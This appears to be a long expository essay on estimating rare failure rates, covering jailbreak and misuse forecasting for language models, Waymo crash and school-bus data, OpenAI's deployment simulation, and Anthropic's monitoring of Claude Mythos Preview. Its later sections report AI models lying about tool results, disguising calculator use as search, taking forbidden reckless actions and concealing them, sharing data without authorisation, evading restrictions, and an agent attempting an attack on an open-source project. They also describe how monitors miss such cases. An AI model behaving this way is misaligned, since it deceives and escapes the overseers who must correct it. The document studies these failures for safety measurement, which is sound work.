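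Jones and colleagues fit the line to only the ten highest values in the test, so errors in those values affect the forecast, and the effect grows the further the forecast extends. If the measured value at one in 1,000 were about three times lower, at 3 in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for one request in 100,000 would be about six times lower, at about 0.3% instead of 1.7%.

"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" tests the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, generated by another language model. In most of these tests, h(x) was a stand-in for the probability of a harmful response to request x, such as the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which the model can compute in a single pass. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests, the paper forecasts the highest value of h among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The average error was 1.7 orders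 of magnitude, or about 50-fold, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method. The paper reports that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, against 72% for the simpler method. A forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is. Jones and colleagues highlight the result for 900 test requests and 90,000 new ones, where 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. That is accurate enough to help decide whether a risk deserves attention, but too coarse to show that training cut the highest value of h tenfold, because the forecasts for the old and new models could be wrong in opposite directions. The failure rate also differs from the highest h because it averages h over all requests, so training that fixes one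 especially bad request can lower the highest h a great deal while barely changing the failure rate.

Angell and colleagues replaced the stand-ins with their own estimates of h(x). They used 30% of their 7,725 rewordings to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. But if they split the rewordings at random, nearly every request in the larger group also appeared in the smaller one with different wording. The result would then show only that the method can forecast the worst case among new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than forecasting it for new requests.

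The forecast assumes that the test requests and later requests come from the same distribution. Even if they do, the test's top ten may not include a rare type of request that behaves differently from the rest, and the fitted line can't predict it.

### Whose requests are they?

The failure rate over random requests depends on the distribution the tester draws them from. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) construct this distribution in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. Their method, RARETRAP, draws a short list of random numbers and uses a second language model, the surrogate, to convert it into a request. The numbers determine a point for each position in the request, and the method fills that position with the surrogate's token nearest to that point. Because the tester controls the random numbers, splitting can move step by step towards requests that produce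 worse behaviour. The method needs only the tested model's answers, so it also works on models whose weights are private.

The RARETRAP experiments covered ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They measured how often a model writes at enormous length or, for the open models, repeats itself endlessly. These failures waste computing, and a program can score them easily. RARETRAP found severe cases in every model, with as few as 200 runs. So few runs leave a wide margin of error. Suppose each stage has 100 runs and one in ten advances. By the formula for splitting, estimating a rate of one in 100 then takes two stages, and the estimate has a relative error of at least 42%. For a rate of one in 100,000, it takes five stages and the error is at least 67%.

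Hardly anyone sends requests like these, because nothing in the construction makes neighbouring tokens form a sentence. Eshra and colleagues say that their probabilities are controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment, and they find that the rates vary a good deal with the surrogate. The fixed distribution still provides a common basis for comparing two models, or two versions of one model. A fall in the rate would show that the model handles strange input better, but it may not handle ordinary requests better, just as the retrained classifier became harder to fool but no better on ordinary stories.

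Wang and colleagues start from a more realistic picture. In their study of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safety training), most users are harmless and a fraction η are adversaries. The rate of policy violations is then

p = ηa + (1 − η)b

where a is the rate among adversaries and b the rate among everyone else. They apply their splitting method, SCARCE, to the internal activations of Llama Guard, a model that checks conversations for unsafe content. For values of η of at least one in 1,000, the estimates differ from the reference rates by 2.6% on average.

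The average difference of 2.6% between the estimates and the references is much smaller than we would expect if the two were independent. The references' confidence intervals extend 27.9% to either side on average. If these are 95% intervals, the references have a standard error of about 14%, and even a perfect estimate would differ from an independent reference by about 11% on average. The close agreement suggests that the estimates and references share some of the same data, and so the same chance errors. This shows that SCARCE can reproduce a reference from its data, but not how close either is to the true rate.

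The measured improvement can also depend heavily on η, which the tester has to assume. Suppose b is one in 100,000, and training cuts a from 10% to 1%. If one user in 1,000 is an adversary, the total rate falls 5.5-fold. If one in 100,000 is, the total rate falls by only 8%, because most violations already come from harmless users. Even if η were known, the adversaries in the study use particular automated methods, and real ones would change their methods once the old ones stopped working. Developers can avoid choosing η by replaying real users' conversations, but as Eshra and colleagues point out, such tests lose resolution when the behaviour is very rare.

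### Before and after safety training

None of these studies was designed to measure how safety training changed the rate of a rare failure. Jones and colleagues came closest in their choice of models, testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku along with the base models, the versions that exist before assistant training. But their headline errors pool all four models and measure the accuracy of the forecasts, not the effect of training. Angell and colleagues compared models from different developers, all already trained for safety. The clearest before-and-after comparison is by Reichherzer and colleagues, who tested Qwen3-8B before and after fine-tuning, but only for one coding mistake on a fixed request.

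For a fixed request, a tester who has the weights of both versions could estimate the rate ratio more directly than by making two separate estimates. Let P₀(y) and P₁(y) be the probabilities that the old and new models write answer y. If the old model is the proposal for the new one, the definition of importance sampling gives

rate ratio = average of P₁(y)/P₀(y) over the old model's failing answers

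If the old model fails once in 1,000 attempts, 100,000 of its answers contain about 100 failures. The tester then only has to compute how likely the new model is to write each of those failures. The new model doesn't have to fail during the test, so the tester can avoid sampling millions of answers if the new model's true failure rate is one in a million.

In long answers, though, a few of the 100 failures may dominate the average. And as in the example with situations A and B, if training replaced the old mistake with one that the old model hardly ever made, the average would be close to zero however often the new mistake occurred.

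## What road mileage can and cannot show

Cars on public roads meet real traffic, so a tester who counts their crashes doesn't need a traffic model. But severe crashes are so rare that a fleet has to drive many millions of miles to have even a few.

### How far a fleet would have to drive

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US policy institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. They treated each mile as an independent trial with a constant chance of failure. Their benchmark was the 2013 US traffic death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

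Suppose the cars never kill anyone. The distance that puts their fatality rate at or below the human one with 95% confidence is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

The rule of three gives the same figure, since 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) is about 275 million miles. Cars that killed people half as often as human drivers do would have only a 22% chance of covering that distance without a death. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

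Kalra and Paddock assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour, or 420,000 miles a week. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, now covers more than 4 million miles a week, nearly ten times as much. The table gives the time needed at both weekly mileages.

| What the fleet has to show | Miles | Years, 100 cars | Years, 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatality rate no higher than the human one, with no deaths | 275 million | 12.5 | 1.3 |
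| Fatality rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 | 42 |
| Fatality rate 20% below the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion | about 500 | 55 |

These distances are minimums because Kalra and Paddock treated the human fatality rate as fixed and exactly known, although it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

The formula behind the last row approximates the number of deaths with a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few deaths. For cars with a fatality rate 80% below that of human drivers, it gives about 177 million miles, less than a fleet with no deaths would need. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles. At its current pace, Waymo would reach that total around the end of 2027.

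Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove safety by test-driving before release. Waymo's mileage is consistent with this conclusion because it comes from running a driverless taxi service, which Waymo could only start after deciding on other evidence that the cars were safe enough.

### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside an estimate of how often average human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its rounded figures, and the intervals treat the human rate as exact.

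| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| A serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

At all three levels, the figures support the claim that Waymo's rate is less than a quarter of the human rate. The gaps are too large to be due to chance, so any serious doubt has to be about whether the two rates are comparable.

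The evidence is weaker for single cities and types of crash. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten crashes with a serious injury or death, and Waymo had none. In Atlanta they would have had about two, so even at the human rate Waymo would have had a roughly 15% chance of having none. Across all cities, Waymo had 9 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment against 13 expected, a difference that is not statistically significant.

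Waymo does not publish a separate figure for deaths because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance. The combined category of serious injuries and deaths can't show how much deaths alone fell, because most of its crashes are not fatal, and fatal and non-fatal crashes may not fall by the same factor.

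### Disputes over the benchmark

Human crash data come mostly from police reports, while Waymo has to report far more minor contacts to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Waymo therefore compares only crashes with injuries or airbag deployments. It also adjusts the human injury rate upward, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 696 and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction in the other two categories, so unreported human crashes there would make its advantage look smaller than it is.

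The count of serious crashes may be too low, because Waymo needs a police report to classify a crash as serious and marks the crash as "unknown" if it can't get one in time. The count is only three, so seven more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to about 83%.

Another dispute is about units. Waymo counts crashed vehicles per mile, while many public statistics count crashes, which involve 1.8 vehicles on average. Using crashes for the human benchmark would cut it by almost half and shrink the reduction in airbag crashes to about 67%. Waymo is right to count vehicles. In its example, two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that crashes after 100 miles has done equally well, and only a count of vehicles shows this.

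Driving conditions are harder to match. The benchmark leaves out motorways, and Waymo weights the human crash rate toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Human drivers crash more often late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. None of the five cities gets much snow, so the results don't apply to snowy roads.

The average human driver is also a low standard, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. An insurance study covering 25 million Waymo miles found 92% fewer injury claims than for all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than for recent models, so the age of cars explains little of the gap.

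Waymo's own researchers did much of this work, but other people can check it. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) passed peer review, and Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counts. The transport journalist Andrew Hawkins reports that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. One gap is dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash.

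### Whether newer software drives better

Having a lower crash rate than human drivers doesn't show that any change to the software made the cars safer. Waymo's figures pool all releases since the service began, because splitting the miles by release would leave too few crashes in each group to compare.

Waymo's website allows one rough comparison over time. In an example there, the first 71.1 million miles included 34 crashes with an airbag deployment. If Waymo counted them the same way later, the next 200.2 million miles included about 46. The rate fell from 0.48 to 0.23 per million miles, and the two-rate test puts the reduction between about 23% and 70%. The human benchmark hardly changed, so a move to safer streets probably doesn't explain the fall. But between the two periods Waymo made many releases, entered new cities, changed its hours of service and may have changed how it counts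 crashes. This is good evidence that the service became safer, but it doesn't show which release helped or whether some releases made things worse.

### The school-bus update

One update was meant to fix a fault in how Waymo's cars responded to stopped school buses. US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers use to notify the regulator of a defect. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An earlier release, dated 20 August 2025, changed how the cars predict what other road users will do, and it reached most of the fleet in mid-September. After that change, a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on too early.

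Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 police citations for this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November. It knew of no collisions, so these incidents do not affect the crash figures above.

The best public counts come from the school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras. In November the district reported 19 violations. Its lawyer said five of them came after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure the district about the update, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. By mid-January the total was 24 (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

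Nobody has published how many stopped buses Waymo's cars met in Austin, so the two-rate test needs an assumption. Suppose the number per school week stayed the same, and that there were 13 school weeks before 17 November and five between then and mid-January, excluding holidays. Nineteen violations before and five after would then mean that the weekly rate fell by about 32%. If the update had changed nothing, a result at least this favourable would occur 31% of the time. The data are compatible with anything from a fivefold fall to a near doubling in the weekly rate.

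The result also depends on the date used to separate violations before the fix from those after it. The five violations after 5 November happened at about the time Waymo was installing the update, and those cars may have had either version. If they count as after the fix, there were 14 violations in the first 11 weeks and 10 in the next seven, so the weekly rate rose slightly.

A year later, NHTSA opened a formal review of whether the fix was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog's account of the regulator's filing, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. NHTSA keeps the total confidential.

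This is weak evidence that the fix failed to lower the failure rate, because the period after the fix was longer and Waymo's cars were driving more. About nine weeks passed between the wide deployment of the faulty release and the end of the fix's installation. Another 35 or so school weeks passed before the review opened. Waymo's mileage also grew, from about two million miles a week when NHTSA began its first investigation in October 2025 to more than four million by mid-2026. If encounters with stopped buses grew in proportion to mileage, the cars had roughly six times as many after the fix as before.

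| Share of incidents after the fix | What happened to the rate |
|---|---|
| 60% | fell by three quarters |
| 86% | stayed the same |
| 95% | roughly tripled |

All three shares are above half. An outsider would need NHTSA's confidential total and the number of stopped buses the cars encountered to choose among them.

Detection also changed. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*, an incident in Atlanta prompted the Austin district to review its bus footage. Once people start looking for a failure, they find more of it, even if it is no more common. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. If that is correct, and the authorities kept looking and issuing citations as before, it would be strong evidence of an improvement, because Austin alone had recorded about one violation per school week. But later releases, rather than the November update,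 could have caused the improvement.

Not every violation had the same cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US federal accident investigators, describes one in Austin on 12 January, after the update. The Waymo car stopped for the bus and sent a remote human assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. The update may therefore have removed the fault Waymo found in October while Waymo cars went on passing school buses for other reasons, and children's safety depends on the rate of violations from all causes.

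Waymo could probably tell from its own logs whether the update reduced the failure rate. Its safety chief told CBS News, in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, that the cars safely handle "thousands" of school-bus encounters a week. If that meant 2,000 encounters a week with stopped buses, 12 citations in about seven weeks would be one failure in roughly 1,200 encounters. At that rate, comparing 12,000 encounters before the update with 12,000 after it would have an 84% chance of detecting a tenfold improvement. Each set of 12,000 would take about six weeks to collect.

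The comparison with human drivers also lacks the data needed to settle it. Waymo says its cars are better than people around school buses, while the safety researcher Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly estimates that they may be ten times worse. By Waymo's account, human drivers in Austin committed more than 10,000 violations a year. Waymo's cars committed 24 in about half a school year, or about 48 a year at that rate. The two rates would be equal if about one in 200 vehicles that met a stopped bus was a Waymo, and Waymo's would be ten times higher if it was one in 2,000. Neither Waymo nor Koopman has published that share.

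### Carrying evidence from one release to the next

Lorenzo Strigini, whose work with Littlewood on failure-free testing appeared earlier, points out that the RAND argument assumes that neither the system nor its use changes (quoted in Jones 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). He and colleagues likewise define a failure rate for one system in one environment. A new release is a different system, so strictly speaking its record starts at zero miles.

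If Waymo replaced its software every four weeks, each release would drive about 16 million miles. With no deaths in that distance, the upper bound on the release's fatality rate would be 17 times the human rate. Showing that a release is better than the one before takes even more driving. The table gives the distance each of two releases would have to drive for an 80% chance of detecting that the rate had halved.

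| Crashes with | Waymo's rate per million miles | Miles for each release | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 58 million | 14 weeks |
| An airbag deployed | 0.29 | 132 million | 33 weeks |
| A serious injury or death | 0.011 | 3.5 billion | 17 years |

A single update will rarely halve the rate of all injury crashes. Detecting a 10% improvement would take about 1.7 billion miles for each release.

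Developers therefore have to carry over some evidence from earlier releases, and they need a reason to believe that it still applies. One reason would be that the new release mostly behaves like the old one. If the two act identically except in a share w of all miles, then

new rate ≤ old rate + w × (new release's failure rate in the miles where they differ)

If the releases behave differently in 1% of miles, the tester can bound the added risk with a hundredth as many miles, as with the partly proven programs described earlier. To do this, the tester must be able to find the situations where the releases differ and reproduce them. Replaying recorded drives through both releases would find many of these situations. But recordings can't show how other drivers would have reacted to a car that behaved differently, and they contain few of the rare situations that cause severe crashes. A retrained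 neural network may also act slightly differently almost everywhere, so the tester has to decide which differences matter.

The school-bus fault shows how this reasoning can go wrong. The feature that kept cars from blocking buses had not caused this behaviour in earlier releases, and the August release changed a different part of the software. Anyone who relied on the feature's good record because it hadn't changed would have missed the fault. Replaying recorded encounters with stopped school buses might have caught it, because a replay compares what the whole car does.

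A company gets better evidence by running the old and new software at the same time on randomly assigned cars, because both groups then have the same weather, streets, school timetable and cameras. Waymo installed its update in 12 days. At the earlier rate, the fleet would have received only about three citations in that time even if every car had kept the old software. A useful comparison would have needed a much longer overlap, with cars that Waymo knew to be faulty still driving past children. When a company knows of a severe fault, it should fix the whole fleet at once and accept weaker evidence about how much the fix helped.

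Waymo relies on its approval process, testing every candidate release against acceptance criteria and using the crash record to check whether the process works. Evidence about the process, rather than the software, then carries over from one release to the next, which is reasonable within limits. By the earlier formula for track records, 50 releases in a row without a serious new fault would support about 98% confidence in the next one. But the process approved the August 2025 release, so Waymo can't claim an unbroken record.

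Conservative Bayesian inference can show how much such a belief reduces the mileage needed. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that a new release has at most a fifth of the human fatality rate. The release would need to drive about 86 million miles without a death to make the expert 95% sure that it is no worse than human drivers. That is less than a third of the 275 million miles needed without the belief, but it would still take Waymo's whole fleet about five months.

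## What records of deployed language models can and cannot show

A recorded conversation is easier to replay than a recorded drive because everything up to the user's latest message is fixed text, and the new model only has to write the next answer. A developer can therefore test a model on requests from hundreds of thousands of real users before anyone has used it.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

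OpenAI published a method for doing this, called *deployment simulation*, in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Run an automated audit on the answers to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
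4. Have a grader, which is a language model with fixed instructions, count each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of answers that contain it is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates with the forecasts.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of its three predecessors. It tracked 11 kinds of disallowed content and nine other behaviours, such as lying about a tool's results. The sample covered only part of normal use, because it left out business customers, programmers using OpenAI's API, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI train on their data.

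The researchers first registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, when GPT-5.4 was already in use but a day before they looked at the outcomes. The table gives six of the 20 forecasts, as rates per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
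| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, and it correctly predicted that needless requests for confirmation would become much rarer. It was wrong about calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web-browsing tool as a calculator and presents the result as a search. The forecast implied that this behaviour would become less than a sixth as common, but it became three times as common. Chance can't explain the error, because a simulation of 200,000 conversations would have contained about 70 cases at the real rate, and the forecast corresponds to about three.

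### Where the forecasts went wrong

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The users' requests were then the ones it had actually received, so any remaining difference from the real rate had to come from the replay. Such differences explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the software generating the answers differed from the software that serves users, and they say they have since fixed this.

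A developer can run a similar check before release by replaying the old model on its own conversations. For harassment, GPT-5.2's simulated rate was 37.6 per 100,000, while its actual rate was 56.0. Scaling the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 by the same factor gives 54.4, much closer to the actual rate of 63.4. This correction works only if the replay misses the same share of both models' failures.

The researchers also compared their method with OpenAI's older test, a fixed set of difficult prompts from real conversations in which models had misbehaved. The comparison covers nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases. In 13 cases the real rate changed by at least 1.5-fold. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the difficult prompts predicted 7. Simulation was right and the prompts wrong in five cases, and the reverse never happened. By the coin test,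 a result this one-sided would occur by luck 3% of the time.

The lead is less certain than that figure suggests. Three of the five cases involved extremist content. Neither model failed on the difficult prompts for that category, so those prompts gave no forecast. If each simulation used about 200,000 conversations, the predicted rise in extremist content rested on roughly one failure for GPT-5.2 and two for GPT-5.4. Nine of the 13 cases come from earlier releases, which the researchers analysed retrospectively.

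A simpler method assumes that nothing changes and uses the old model's rate as the forecast. Simulation did better than this on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better (p ≈ 0.66). Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, simulation did better on eight. That is encouraging, but a developer can identify these behaviours only after release. The score also gives most weight to common behaviours. Fabricated facts moved the total about 70 times as much as extremism did, so the test shows little about how well simulation forecasts rare failures.

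Replay still has an advantage over comparing the live records of two models, because both models answer the same requests under the same instructions. In live use, users' requests change over time and OpenAI changes the standing instructions given to the model, so a rate may halve after a release for reasons unrelated to training. For the typical behaviour, Williams and colleagues found that the rate varied more from week to week during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Replay also makes it less of a concern than in ordinary evaluations that a model will recognise a test, since GPT-5.2 took 5.1% of the simulated conversations for tests, compared with 5.4% of the real ones.

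### How rare a failure the replay can measure

The paper and its announcement give different lower limits, because they answer different questions. One of the registered hypotheses was that GPT-5.4's real traffic contained no new kind of misbehaviour at a rate of about 0.003% or higher. The researchers assumed that the audit would find any behaviour that occurred at least ten times in the sample. They also allowed for up to ten unknown behaviours and split the permitted 5% error among them, which leaves 0.5% for each. If n is the number of conversations and θ the rate, the condition is

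P(fewer than 10 cases) ≤ 0.05/10 = 0.005

This requires an expected count, nθ, of 20. With n at about 700,000, θ is 0.00286%, or one in 35,000 answers. If a perfect detector found nothing in the same sample, the rule of three would give an upper limit of one in 230,000. The auditors' limit is almost seven times higher because they don't know what they are looking for and may overlook a behaviour that occurs only a few times.

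OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the lowest measurable rate of a behaviour at one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a simulation with 200,000 conversations would contain one failure on average, and none 37% of the time.

Detecting a halving of the failure rate with 80% power requires about 39 expected failures from the old model. With 200,000 separate conversations per model, the old rate must therefore be at least 20 per 100,000, and only nine of the 20 behaviours were that common in GPT-5.2. For a failure that occurs once in a million answers, each model would need about 39 million replayed conversations. Drawing several answers to each request would help only with failures that depend on chance. Williams and colleagues suggest a form of importance sampling that favours the more dangerous conversations.

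### Replaying the work of agents

Agent sessions are harder to replay because they depend on files, programs and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would also risk the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' replies. They gave this second model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to some services.

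The researchers tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex. A third model saw a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. With all the extra information, it picked the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without that information, it did so 11.6% of the time. Realistic endings don't guarantee realistic failure rates, but OpenAI also reports that when the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour matched the real ones just about within the margin of error.

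### Cover-ups by Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners, reports rates from real use that are far lower than OpenAI's. Early versions, which Anthropic's staff began using on 24 February 2026, occasionally took reckless actions to finish a task. In a few cases they did something they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to conceal it.

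According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company then added reinforcement-learning tasks that tempt the model into actions such as gaining extra permissions or destroying data, and penalise it for them. The new tasks did not imitate the situations in which staff had seen the failures, so any improvement in those situations would have to come from the model generalising. Mythos Preview is one of the few public examples of a developer training a model to stop a severe, very rare failure and then looking for the effect in real use.

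Automated monitors scan the logs of the model's work inside Anthropic. The rates below are the upper bounds the company reports. A transcript records a whole session, and a completion is one piece of the model's output in that session.

| Behaviour | Reported rate | Clear cases in the final version |
|---|---|---|
| Covering up a violation | below 1 in 1,000,000 coding transcripts | none found |
| Clearly dishonest behaviour | below 1 in 500,000 completions | none found |
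| Unauthorised sharing of data | below 1 in 500,000 completions | yes |
| Trying to get around restrictions | below 1 in 10,000 completions | yes, to a lesser extent |

The first two rows can't show which failure was more common because their rates use different units. If a session contains 100 completions, one dishonest completion in 500,000 could mean one affected session in 5,000.

### What no clear cover-ups in the final version means

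The report of no clear cover-ups in the final version omits how many of its transcripts the monitors read, and the strength of the claim depends on that number. The table shows what finding no cover-ups would establish if the monitors caught every one. The last column gives the chance of finding none if training had changed nothing and the rate were still one in a million.

| Clean transcripts of the final version | 95% upper bound on the rate | Chance of a clean record with no improvement |
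|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30 in a million | 90% |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 37% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 5% |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | practically zero |

Bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes about three million transcripts with no failures. Anthropic published the card 42 days after staff first used an early version of the model. Collecting three million transcripts in 42 days would require about 71,000 a day, and the final version was in use for only part of that time.

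Having few cover-ups in the earlier versions also limits what the comparison can show. Suppose monitoring found three by the earlier versions and none by the final version. With equal numbers of transcripts before and after, that difference is too small for the coin test, which needs at least five against none. The final version would need at least 1.7 times as many transcripts as the earlier ones, with no cover-ups in any of them, to show an improvement at the 5% level.

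The broader record is more informative. Anthropic counted "a few dozen significant incidents" of reckless behaviour in internal use, nearly all of them by earlier versions. If there were 36 incidents and the final version caused two, so few would be unlikely by chance if that version accounted for at least about a sixth of the use. If it accounted for a twentieth, about two incidents would be expected without any improvement. Even a real fall might not be due to training alone, because Anthropic also added technical barriers to unauthorised data sharing after it found that problem.

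Missed cases would weaken all these bounds. In one check described in the *Alignment Risk Update*, staff planted five transcripts of staged misbehaviour in a day's traffic, and the later stages of the monitoring brought four to researchers' attention. If the monitors catch 80% of cover-ups, the number of clean transcripts needed rises from three million to 3.75 million. But catching four out of five is also consistent with a catch rate as low as 34%, which would raise the number to nearly nine million. During the deployment, Anthropic switched to a monitor that did better in most of its tests, which makes a clean final record more convincing. However, it also regularly updates the filters that decide what researchers see, without measuring how many cases the new filters miss.

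Anthropic warns that the rate of cover-ups may be higher in other settings, particularly where it is more obvious to the model that a cover-up is possible. The traffic it monitors comes mostly from its own staff, who may give the model different tasks and permissions than outside users do. It also says that the final version does not appear to be completely free of the tendency towards reckless actions, and it urges partners not to use the model where such actions could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

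The same record is good evidence that real use reveals failures that tests miss. Anthropic tested the first version for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, partly by replaying a week of real coding requests from inside the company. The most worrying behaviour emerged only later, in monitored use. One reason Anthropic gives is that many of the worst behaviours are so rare that finding them takes many transcripts.

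### Later reports and missing records

rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) recounts that Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" in April to "low" by August, mainly because an agent had attempted an attack on a real open-source software project. That one event changed the company's assessment more than the measured rates had. Anthropic acknowledged that its formal arguments probably still supported the "very low" rating. The attempted attack doesn't contradict the April figures, which covered particular behaviours in particular traffic.

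Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes expanding the monitoring to most of the company's other internal use of agents. If the added traffic is riskier than the coding sessions, the overall rate could rise without any change in the model. Comparing later rates with the April ones will therefore require care unless Anthropic keeps reporting the old categories separately.

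Sometimes the record needed to estimate a failure rate doesn't exist. For about a year up to April 2026, classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on conversations between Anthropic's models and the company's contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging of suspicious exchanges. The contractors had around 133 million exchanges with the models. If reliable classifiers had checked them all and found no violations, the rule of three would have put the rate below one in 44 million. Without those checks, the exchanges support no bound unless someone searches the raw transcripts.

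### Who can check these figures

Outsiders can't read private conversations, so they can check a company's rates only indirectly. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether public conversations could substitute for private ones. They randomly sampled about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users had agreed to publication in exchange for free access to older models in 2023 and 2024. They had newer OpenAI models write the last answer in each conversation, then compared the graded failure rates with those in OpenAI's private traffic.

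In the main study, forecasts from the public conversations for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The public conversations also elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about its real rate, although the behaviour was new with that model. But when Williams and colleagues used them to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, the predictions were right only 63.9% of the time. An outsider who used public conversations to check a claim that a new version had improved would often get the direction of the change wrong.

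The public conversations are least useful for measuring agents' failures, because few of them involve tools or long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most connected with such work than for the rest. Even if the conversations were typical, outsiders could not use 100,000 of them to test a one-in-a-million claim, because a failure needs a rate of about one in 33,000 to have a 95% chance of appearing at all. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which the graders use to detect some kinds of dishonesty.

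Replaying public requests does allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of them to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each answer contained any misbehaviour. Eleven of the models also appeared in a ranking based on Anthropic's automated tests, and the two rankings put them in almost the same order. Sheahan and Carroll warn that both rankings may mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up, and that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Their ranking hardly changed with a different judge, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

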